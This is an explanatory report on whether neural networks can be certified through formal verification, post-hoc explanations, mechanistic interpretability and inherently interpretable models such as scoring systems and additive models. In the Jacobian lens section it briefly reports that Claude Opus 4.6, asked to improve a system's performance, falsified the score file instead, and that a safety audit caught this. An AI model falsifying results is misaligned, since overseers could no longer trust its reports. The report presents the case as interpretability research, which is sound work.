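An assessor may also want exact answers about a single decision. For example, at a pressure of 90 bar, the boiler tree outputs a shutdown at any temperature, so the pressure alone determines the output. Checking such a claim is another verification query, with some inputs fixed and the rest varying.

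In 2020 Pablo Barceló and colleagues worked out how much computing time it takes to answer several questions of this kind for models with yes-or-no inputs. In the table, "fast" means the time grows moderately with the size of the model. "Hard" means no fast method exists unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong.

| Question about one decision | Single tree | Linear model | Network |
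|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to reverse it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Do these inputs settle it alone? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set that settles it? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| How many settings of the other inputs keep it the same? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

Networks do worst overall, which supports the common view that they are less interpretable. But neither of the simple models allows every question to be answered quickly. Even when a decision tree is easy to follow, the shortest complete reason for its answer can be hard to find.

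Shahaf Bassan, Guy Katz and colleagues extended this work to ensembles in 2025. They found that explaining an ensemble of a few trees is tractable, but becomes intractable as the number of trees grows, even if each tree has a fixed small size. With linear models, combining even a fixed small number makes the problem intractable.

### What makes a proof cheap

The computation a proof requires depends on how many combinations the verifier has to rule out, which is only loosely related to whether people can read the model. Nobody can say what the weights of an ACAS Xu network mean, yet verifiers answer every query about it in under two minutes. A sum of a hundred readable trees may be too hard to verify. The fourth premise of the argument, that people can prove things about simpler models, is therefore true of single trees and linear models but not of models that combine many simple parts.

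An engineer who needs proofs may do better with a model that has few inputs or a monotone form than with one that merely looks familiar, and that model could be a small neural network. Such models help most in control and monitoring, where the inputs are a few physical quantities and engineers can say what the output should be. They help little with the pedestrian detector, because nobody has written down the property to prove.

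## Explaining a network after it is trained

A post-hoc explanation is meant to give people an account of the trained network that they can follow. Unlike a proof, it doesn't need a written property to start from. If the account were good enough, it would give reviewers a design to read, and the second premise of the argument would be much weaker.

### Saliency maps, SHAP and surrogates

A *saliency map* marks the pixels that most affected an output. The basic method uses the same calculus as training, but calculates the slope of an output score S, such as the score for "runway", with respect to each pixel:

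importance of pixel i = ∂S/∂xᵢ.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several refinements. Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes as a blank image gradually changes into the real one. Guided Backpropagation sets negative slopes to zero as it works back through the units. GradCAM uses the outputs of the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map.

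Other methods vary the network's inputs without examining its internal workings. LIME alters one input in many small ways and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the inputs. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) says that SHAP considers all combinations of inputs and measures how the prediction changes. A *surrogate* is a readable model, such as a decision tree, that developers train to copy the network's outputs.

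An explanation of one decision may reveal little, as the landing-gear warning shows. When both conditions are true, SHAP can compare this with the case in which neither is, by making them true one at a time in each order. The second condition to become true sets off the warning, so each condition gets the credit in one of the two orders and scores ½. If the programmer had typed OR instead of AND, the first condition to become true would set off the warning, and each would again score ½. Slopes don't reveal the mistake either. With both inputs at 1, the correct unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) has a slope of 1 for each input, and so does the faulty unit without the −1. An engineer could find the mistake by explaining a case in which only the flaps are past the limit, but testing that case would find it too.

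### Must explanations be wrong?

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explanation that always matched the network would be a readable model that could replace it. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and users can't tell when. She gives the example of an explanation that disagrees with the original model 10% of the time, and concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

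An explanation may predict every output of a model and still give the wrong reasons. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses only those two factors can make similar predictions. Rudin prefers to call such approximations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

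Her dilemma is strongest against surrogates meant to stand for a whole network. An explanation can be exactly true of one decision without replacing the network. For example, a proof might show that a controller will shut a boiler down at 90 bar whatever the temperature. A surrogate that is sometimes wrong can also provide evidence if its error has a known limit. Suppose a network scores the danger in a boiler from 0 to 1 and shuts the boiler down above 0.5, and someone has proved that a readable decision tree's score is always within 0.1 of the network's. If the tree gives at least 0.7 whenever the pressure is above 80 bar, the network must give at least 0.6 and shut the boiler down. The developer might still keep the network because it is more accurate in borderline cases.

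Engineers can also measure, without labelled data, how often a surrogate and a network disagree. At 10,000 inputs a second, a computer could compare their answers on three billion inputs in about three and a half days. If all the answers matched, the 3/T rule would put the disagreement rate below one in a billion, provided the inputs were typical of those in service. But as Rudin points out, a developer with such a good surrogate could install it in place of the network.

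Explanations with unknown errors are still useful for finding faults, but much less useful for ruling them out. If a map highlights a printed note, like those on the horse pictures described earlier, an engineer can put the note on another picture and see whether the network's answer changes. The result is evidence about the network even if the map is unreliable. If the map highlights the horse instead, the engineer may see nothing suspicious and stop looking, even though the map could be wrong.

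### Testing the maps

Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests of whether a saliency map depends on the network at all. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and made a new map at each stage. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network on the shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't be showing why the correctly trained network is right.

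Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed after the researchers had randomised every layer, so they gave no information about what the network had learned. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the map's values changed almost immediately, but people could still see the shape of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. A reviewer who judged these maps by eye could therefore have approved a network that had learned nothing about birds.

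Researchers later disputed what the tests measure. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results of the random-weight test depend on the images. When the pictures contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed, as did plain gradients. The paper also notes that nobody knows what the correct map of an ordinary picture would look like. This disagreement is a problem for certification because the developer would have to show that the map is right.

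Even an accurate map only shows where the important pixels are. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one picture. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a similar criticism of medical AI in 2021. A map may highlight part of a chest X-ray without showing whether the network responded to signs of pneumonia, the outline of the heart or a texture that came from the scanner. Doctors may assume the network responded to whatever they would have noticed themselves. Ghassemi and her colleagues concluded that doctors cannot rely on current methods for reassurance about an individual decision, and recommended thorough validation instead.

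SHAP scores can also vary for reasons largely unrelated to the method. Poiret and colleagues compared the scores of models with similar accuracy on five public datasets, though none of the models were neural networks. The scores varied widely when the models had learned from fewer than 128 examples, and gradually converged with more data. Each set of scores may have described its own model correctly, since models can reach similar accuracy by using different inputs. But an engineer who treats one model's scores as facts about real boilers or patients could be badly misled.

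### What practitioners expect

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), Fresz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on explainable AI and certification. The experts had used explanations successfully to find errors, check whether a model was plausible and understand their data. They had also seen projects fail because the intended readers couldn't understand the explanations or had no time for them. Many used SHAP because it is free and easy to run, despite doubting its reliability.

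Some of the experts expected explanation to have little influence on certification. Others wanted to include it because it prevents defects, but only as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Nearly all the experts agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, at least without studying users. Several recommended simple, interpretable models wherever possible.

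Two of them raised a more basic problem. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, and generally assume that the evidence is correct. But explanation methods can produce false evidence even when everyone is honest, and different methods can explain the same decision differently. Certifiers would therefore need to examine how the developer produced the explanation, which takes expertise they may not have. This problem already matters in the car industry, where the standard ISO 21448 recommends analysing whether a model's decisions rely on relevant data and, according to Fresz and colleagues, allows this analysis to serve as a pass/fail criterion.

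These results are opinions from a small sample of experts. Fresz and colleagues recruited them through their own networks, and all of them came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The interviews took place in early 2024, when several experts hoped that newer methods, including mechanistic interpretability, would do better.

### Recovering the network's own algorithm

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to use a network's weights and internal values to work out the algorithm it has learned. A successful account would answer Rudin's complaint about unfaithful explanations, because it would describe the network's own steps. Researchers look for *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept, and *circuits*, which are the parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour.

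Single units rarely correspond to single concepts, because one unit may respond to several unrelated things and one concept may be spread over many units. A common remedy is to train a second network to express a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large collection. The finding mentioned at the start of this report, that a landing network relies "largely" on image content, came from decomposing the network's internal values. It is encouraging, but it sets no limit on the cases where the network relies on something else.

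*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reviews what such methods had achieved for language models. One produced circuits with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections, too many to review by hand. Another, called attribution graphs, traces how features affect one another in commercial models. It doesn't fully explain attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier parts of a text, and each graph covers only one prompt.

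### Networks trained to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the training instead. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then had few connections, which made it harder for the model to spread a concept over many units.

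The researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it while holding everything outside the circuit at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

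The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early layer produces one signal for any quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching mark. A reviewer can follow these steps much as they would follow ordinary code.

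Another circuit determines whether to close a nested list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, and the complete model did close long nested lists wrongly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A design review should give this kind of result. By reading the circuit, the researchers found a requirement that lists be short, which is a derived requirement in the terms of aviation's software standard.

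But the tasks are much simpler than finding a runway. The researchers studied only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. At that rate, one person would need about four and a half years to study a thousand behaviours. That might be practical for an aircraft function, but someone would first have to list all the behaviours. The standard for accepting a circuit was also modest, usually a loss of 0.15 on the task. In the usual units, that means the circuit gives the right answer a probability of about 86% in a typical case. Keeping more connections makes a circuit more accurate but harder to read.

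Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could not scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they don't expect the method to produce leading models. The extra computing might matter less for a small control network, but they tested only language models. They also connected a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that changing a readable signal in the sparse model changed the ordinary model's output. They call these results preliminary.

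*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The remaining weights would still be a problem for a reviewer who has to find a reason for every line of a design. Sparse models are also closer to what Rudin recommends than to post-hoc explanation, because developers constrain them before training.

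### Circuits with a guarantee

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing parts of a model at their average values is an imperfect test of a circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces this kind of test with a proof. The researchers give a verifier the complete network and a copy in which everything outside the circuit is set to zero. The verifier searches a given region for an input on which the two outputs differ by more than a chosen tolerance. If it proves there is none, the researchers remove another part of the circuit and try again.

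For comparison, they built circuits by the usual method, which checks only sampled inputs. The table shows how many of these circuits stayed within the tolerance for every small change to the images.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Time to certify one circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
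| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 units | 15.8 units | 10 minutes |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft | 9.5% | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second per circuit, but most of the resulting circuits failed. For the taxiing aircraft, more than nine in ten failed, although adding an average of one filter fixed them. An assessor should therefore be wary of any circuit that researchers have checked only on examples.

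A certified circuit also limits unintended behaviour, because the rest of the network cannot change the output by more than the tolerance anywhere in the region. This is close to what coverage measures are supposed to show for ordinary code. But the regions contain only small changes to chosen images, and the method works only for networks that verifiers can handle. The proof identifies the filters that matter, but people still have to work out what each one detects.

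There may also be more than one correct circuit. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two yes-or-no inputs, whose six parts combine to output the second input. One part passes on the second input, so it is a complete circuit by itself. Two other parts produce the same output by combining the first input with a signal for whether the inputs differ. The two circuits share no parts, and neither contains anything unnecessary. An assessor given only one circuit would have a correct account of the output but not of everything the network computes.

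### Reading words inside a language model

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculate which internal activity, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to output that word, now or later. This lets them translate the activity at any point into a ranked list of words.

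The lists can reveal intermediate steps that never appear in the output. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model Claude answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" at an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6, so the pattern affected the answer. The lens also helped in a safety audit. Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but falsified the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens while it wrote the false values.

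Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, puts these patterns at less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed a Spanish text. The model then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the text, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The change had not reached the information that controlled the writing. A suspicious word in the lens is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

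Anthropic describes the lens as imperfect, partly because it only finds concepts that match a single vocabulary entry. A researcher at Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings on another model. The method is also hard to apply to a runway detector, because it outputs coordinates and has no vocabulary.

### What an assessor would need

When assessors review ordinary code, they read the same source code that the programmer will compile for the aircraft. An explanation of a network is separate from the network itself, so before assessors can rely on it in the same way, it must be *faithful*, meaning that it describes how the network produces its outputs, and *complete*, meaning that it covers all of the network's behaviour in the operating domain. If it falls short of either, it needs a *bound* on how much it misses, small enough for the assurance level.

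| Method | Faithful? | Complete? | Bound on what it misses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Disputed | No, covers one decision | No |
| SHAP | To the effect of inputs, not the steps between | No, usually covers one decision | No |
| Surrogate | To outputs, where it agrees | Covers the whole input range, with errors | Only if someone proves or measures one |
| Circuit in a sparse transformer | Largely, in tests on simple tasks | No, covers one task | No |
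| Certified circuit | To outputs, within a tolerance | Only near chosen images | Yes, near those images |
| Jacobian lens | Partly | No, misses most activity | No |

Only the certified-circuit method includes a proven bound, and that bound covers only small regions. Its circuits are in small image networks, and someone still has to interpret them. The most readable circuits are in sparse language models and have no such bound. A sparse network with certified circuits could in principle be readable and have a proven bound. An assessor would then have a design to review, but a pedestrian detector would still lack a specification.

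## Interpretable model classes and what people find by reading them

Developers who want a design that people can review can also build one from the start, instead of trying to recover it from a network. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe the general method as a search for the model that minimises

average loss + C × complexity.

The constant C sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for simplicity. Each class of model has its own measure of complexity.

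### Trees and rule lists

For a decision tree, complexity is usually the number of leaves. Suppose the loss is the share of wrong answers and C, the penalty per leaf, is 0.01. A tree with four leaves and 12% errors scores 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16. A tree with nine leaves and 8% errors scores 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17, so the smaller tree is better because its score is lower. An extra leaf improves the score only if it removes more than one error per hundred examples.

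Finding the best tree is NP-complete, so most software builds trees greedily. It picks the question that best separates the examples, does the same in each branch, and prunes the result, but never goes back to change an early question. This can produce a poor tree. Suppose a boiler is in danger when exactly one of two valves is open, and each valve is open half the time. Knowing the state of only one valve doesn't help predict danger, so a greedy program may start with an irrelevant question that happens to separate the examples slightly better.

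Newer, exact programs search for the best tree directly, using branch and bound to rule out large groups of trees at once. In a comparison by Rudin and colleagues on a standard test problem, the greedy program CART built a tree with 16 leaves that got 69% of new cases right, while the exact program GOSDT found one with 9 leaves that got 73% right. In 2021, exact methods could handle thousands of examples and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2025) reports that they still scale poorly to large datasets.

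A *rule list* is a tree with only one long branch, like the boiler tree described earlier. Developers fit rule lists the same way as other trees, with a penalty for each rule. Each rule applies only when none of the earlier ones do, so someone who reads the tenth rule by itself may misunderstand it. Some developers require the predicted risk to fall from each rule to the next, which puts the most urgent cases at the top.

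Trees and lists become harder to read as they grow. Upadhya and Cohen cite evidence that people's understanding of a tree depends strongly on the length of its paths and the number of its leaves. A tree can grow because it has to test the same feature several times. Upadhya and Cohen let a single test cover several ranges, such as whether a temperature is between 20 and 30 degrees or above 50. In a toy example, this reduced a tree from six tests to two.

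### Scoring systems

A *scoring system* adds up a few small whole numbers, so people can use it without a computer. Rudin and colleagues give one for sleep apnoea. A patient gets four points for being 60 or older, four for high blood pressure, two for a body mass index of at least 30 and two more if it is at least 40. Women lose six points. Anyone who scores more than 1 should have a diagnostic test.

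A reader can see that a man qualifies with any one of these findings. A woman needs eight points before the deduction, so she must have at least two of the following three: age over 60, high blood pressure, and a body mass index of at least 40. A doctor can then judge whether such a large difference between men and women makes sense.

Developers have often made risk scores with whole-number weights by fitting ordinary weights and rounding them. But if two features have weights of 5.3 and 6.1 and ten others have weights of 0.3, rounding removes all ten, even though together they could add 3 to the score. Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin's program RiskSLIM searches for the best whole-number weights directly.

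### A seizure score worked by hand

Critically ill patients can have seizures that only an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, will show. Monitoring every patient for days is expensive, so doctors need to know who is most at risk. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, used RiskSLIM to build a risk score from 5,427 recordings from three hospitals. They limited the score, called 2HELPS2B, to at most six items, with weights between −10 and 10.

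| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Repeating discharges or slow waves on one side of the brain, or independent discharges on both | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Extra fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| An earlier seizure, known or suspected | 1 |

Take a patient with bleeding in the brain whose arm has been twitching. The EEG shows discharges on one side, repeating once a second. The suspected seizure and the discharges count for one point each, so the score is 2. The published risks all fit the formula

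risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score)),

which gives 1/(1 + e) ≈ 27%. If the discharges came three times a second, the score would be 3 and the risk 50%.

*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six hospitals.

| Score | Predicted risk | Seizures in the original data | Seizures in the new patients |
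|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% or more | 84% or more | 93% |

The typical gap between predicted and actual risk was 4.0 percentage points in the new patients, compared with 2.7 in the original data. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had a seizure scores higher than one who did not, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The score's AUC was 0.819 in the original data and 0.804 in the new patients. In 2017 the researchers also fitted a model with 21 variables and unrounded weights, which had an AUC of 0.837, so the simple score was slightly less accurate.

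The score also works with only the first hour of the recording, provided there was no seizure in that hour. Of the patients who scored 0, 3.1% had a seizure later, and the researchers recommend no further monitoring for them. They recommend 12 hours for a score of 1, after which the remaining risk was 4.0%, and at least 24 hours for a score of 2 or more, after which it was 3.1%.

Reports of the score's effect in hospitals are less consistent. Duke University's *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives* claims that after a year of use, monitoring time per patient had fallen by 63.6%, hospitals could monitor nearly three times as many patients, and savings had reached $6.1 million. BioSpace's *Groundbreaking Research Predicts Seizures, Saves Millions* (2019) reports savings of more than $7 million and twice as many patients monitored. Rudin works at Duke, so the university's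 claim is not an independent evaluation.

A conference abstract, *Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU*, reports that patients at low and moderate risk had less monitoring with no effect on seizure detection. But doctors also monitored high-risk patients for less time and detected notably fewer seizures in them, which is a safety concern. The sample was too small to show whether the shorter monitoring was the reason. Reading the score would not show this either, because it depends on how doctors use the result.

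But reading can expose unclear definitions. The 2017 paper gives a point for any of five repeating patterns faster than two per second. The 2020 paper leaves out one of them, generalised rhythmic delta activity (slow waves across the whole brain), because its frequency is not associated with seizures. A patient whose only finding was a fast pattern of this kind would score 1 under the 2017 definition and be monitored for 12 hours, but would score 0 under the 2020 definition and be monitored for one. The 2020 paper presents its definition as the original one, so the 2017 paper may just be loosely worded. Either way, a hospital can find the discrepancy by comparing two short lists.

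Five of the six items also depend on a person who can read an EEG. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) notes that neurologists train extensively to recognise these patterns. The readable model only combines findings that people have already made, so it doesn't show that a readable model could find the patterns in the raw signal. A runway detector has to find patterns in its raw input itself, which is harder.

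### Additive models

A scoring system can only add a fixed number of points when a value crosses a line. A *generalised additive model* (GAM) replaces the points with a curve for each feature. For the probability p of an event such as death, its usual form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve that depends on one feature. The seizure score is a special case in which β₀ is −3 and each curve is a single step. A reader can plot every curve and see, for example, how the risk changes with age when everything else stays the same.

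In the boosted version, the program starts with flat curves and improves them a little at a time. Suppose the model gives every patient a 10% risk of death, but 20% of those over 80 died. The program fits a tiny tree that uses only age, splits the patients at 80, and raises the age curve slightly above that point. It does the same for blood pressure and each of the other features, then repeats the whole cycle many times. Adding up all the trees for one feature gives a single curve, so a model made of thousands of trees can be shown as one graph per feature, which would be impossible if a tree mixed several features.

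Some effects depend on two features at once, such as age and body temperature. Developers can add a few terms for pairs of features and draw each as a heat map. More terms may improve accuracy, but the reviewer then has more to check.

A *monotonicity constraint* prevents a curve from falling (or rising) as its feature increases. Engineers can impose it by building the curve only from upward steps. For example, a pressure curve that adds 1 above 60 bar and another 2 above 80 takes the values 0, 1 and 3. The constraint helps when engineers already know the right direction but the data are too noisy or misleading to show it.

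### The asthma rule

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues published the best-known case of someone catching a fault by reading a model. A project in the 1990s had aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple linear model. But another team had trained a rule-based model on the same data, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

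Patients with asthma who caught pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept them alive. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned, so the project chose logistic regression for use with patients.

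Caruana and his colleagues later fitted an additive model, with terms for pairs of features, to records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and anyone could see this in its graph. A history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably because those patients got care sooner. An expert could simply delete or redraw the asthma term without changing the rest of the model.

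As with the printed notes on the horse pictures, an ordinary test would not have found this fault. Test patients from the same hospitals had received the same intensive care, so correcting the model could even lower its test score.

However, deleting the term sets asthma's effect on the predicted risk to zero, when asthma may well raise the risk for patients who stay at home. Nobody could estimate the size of that effect from the hospitals' records, because few patients with asthma had gone untreated. A monotonicity constraint on asthma would have had a similar result, but only if somebody had anticipated the problem.

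In this case, the readable model was no less accurate than two methods that combine many trees and are much harder to read. Its AUC was about 0.86, and theirs was about 0.85. The 2015 comparison did not include a neural network.

### People who saw the workings

Rudin and colleagues argue that readable models let users decide whether to trust a model, not that readability makes users trust it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested how well people make that decision, using four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online.

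Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predicted price. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with rare exceptions, the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

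In the first experiment, participants practised on 10 apartments and then estimated the prices of 12 more. For each one, they first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs. The model was more accurate than the participants, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

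The last two apartments were chosen to test whether people would catch the model's mistakes. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model greatly overpriced it because it did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People who saw the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who had not seen them.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Effect of showing the weights on correcting the mistake |
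|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Less correction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical American prices | Less correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about the unusual layout | Less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The other trap was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment, so its true price was known. In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's weights made larger errors in estimating its price than people who saw a black-box model, and people with no model did best.

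Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers distracted people from the strange layout. The fourth experiment supports this, since a warning about the layout removed the difference. But that experiment also left out the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, which in the earlier experiments may have fixed a high price in the minds of those who understood the model best. On ordinary apartments, people did worst when they saw the weights of the eight-feature model, which suggests that showing people a complicated model can be worse than hiding it.

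The participants were members of the public who earned between $1.00 and $2.50 for the task, and nobody would be hurt if they got a price wrong. They worked with one kind of model and had no special knowledge of property. Doctors or pilots might do better, but they might also have less time.

### Assessors and operators

These participants were more like operators than assessors. An operator must decide a particular case, perhaps in seconds, and notice if the model is wrong about it, whereas an assessor has weeks before the model is used to look for the kinds of cases it would get wrong. The experiments are good evidence that operators will not necessarily catch a model's mistakes just because they can see its workings, but they did not test whether assessors would.

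The experimenters used their model as an assessor would. They saw from its weights that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and designed the trap apartments accordingly. They say this would have been harder with a black box. The people who understood the asthma rule also had time and medical knowledge. At an hour per graph, an assessor could go through an additive model with 46 features in about six working days, and could ask a doctor about every odd-looking curve.

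In both cases, people found a fault, so neither shows how often a reviewer would miss one. In a 2020 study, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, including Caruana, observed 11 data scientists working with additive models and SHAP, then surveyed 197. They found that data scientists often trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the graphs showed. An authority that relied on such reviews would therefore need to check the reviewers as well as the model.

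A reviewer can also see a fault where there is none. The eight-feature apartment model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms. This corrects for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, which already count towards the price, but it looks like a mistake. The asthma term looked just as strange, and it was dangerous. A reviewer could not tell from the graphs alone which of the two to remove.

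## Accuracy on tabular data

Reviewers can find faults in a readable model, but that helps little if the model performs too badly to use, as many people in machine learning expect. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that accuracy generally requires more complex methods, and he gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Rudin says it is a myth that accuracy and interpretability must be traded off. She reproduces a well-known chart of the trade-off from DARPA, the American defence research agency, and points out that it wasn't plotted from data and has no units on its axes.

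Her claim is narrower than the word "myth" suggests. In 2019 she applied it mainly to structured data that an analyst has prepared and whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds a second condition, that the outcomes are noisy. Two defendants of the same age with the same record may behave differently after release, so no model can predict both correctly from those facts. Recognizing a chair in a photograph doesn't involve this noise, because the photograph determines the correct label.

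Rudin counts more models as simple than Breiman probably did. He seems to have had in mind linear models and the greedy decision trees of the 1980s. She includes any model that fits on a sheet of paper, such as an additive model or a decision tree found by exact search.

### Many models that are nearly as good

Breiman named the effect behind Rudin's argument after *Rashomon*, a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Many datasets likewise allow very different models with almost the same accuracy. For a class of models F, the Rashomon set is

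R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ },

where L is the loss on the training data, f* is the model in F with the lowest loss, and θ is the margin. If the loss is the share of wrong answers and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set:

Rashomon ratio = (number of models in R(θ)) / (number of models in F).

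If many models are nearly as good as the best, some of them may be simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give an example with 100,000 models, of which 1% are near-best. Suppose 526 of the 100,000 are simple enough to read and are randomly distributed through the class. The chance that none of them is near-best is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%, so a readable near-best model almost certainly exists. If only ten of the 100,000 were near-best, the chance that at least one of those ten was readable would be about 5%.

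### What noise does

For example, a boiler's records might show whether the pressure is high and whether each of two relief valves is stuck. The boiler is in danger if the pressure is high or both valves are stuck. These three conditions have eight possible combinations, with ten records of each, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for predicting danger from them. A very simple rule that uses only the pressure is wrong for one combination, low pressure with both valves stuck.

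If every outcome follows the true pattern, the simple rule gets ten of the 80 records wrong and the best rule gets none wrong. Now suppose that causes nobody recorded, such as corrosion, reverse the outcome in four of every ten records. The best rule gets 32 records wrong. For the combination that the simple rule misjudges, it gets six records wrong instead of four, so its total is 34. In general, misjudging a combination that makes up a share s of the records adds

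s × (1 − 2ρ)

to the error rate, where ρ is the share of outcomes reversed.

| Outcomes reversed | Errors of the best rule | Errors of the simple rule | Rules within 5 points of the best, out of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 1 |
| 30% | 30% | 35% | 9 |
| 40% | 40% | 42.5% | 37 |

The Rashomon ratio rises from 0.4% to 14%, and the simple rule joins the set.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a second route, which has four steps and depends on the analyst's own choices.

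1. Noise makes the measured loss vary more. For a model that is wrong with probability e, the variance of the loss on one case is e(1 − e), which is 0.09 at an error rate of 10% and 0.21 at 30%. On 100 test cases, chance alone typically moves the measured error by 3 points at the lower rate and 4.6 at the higher.
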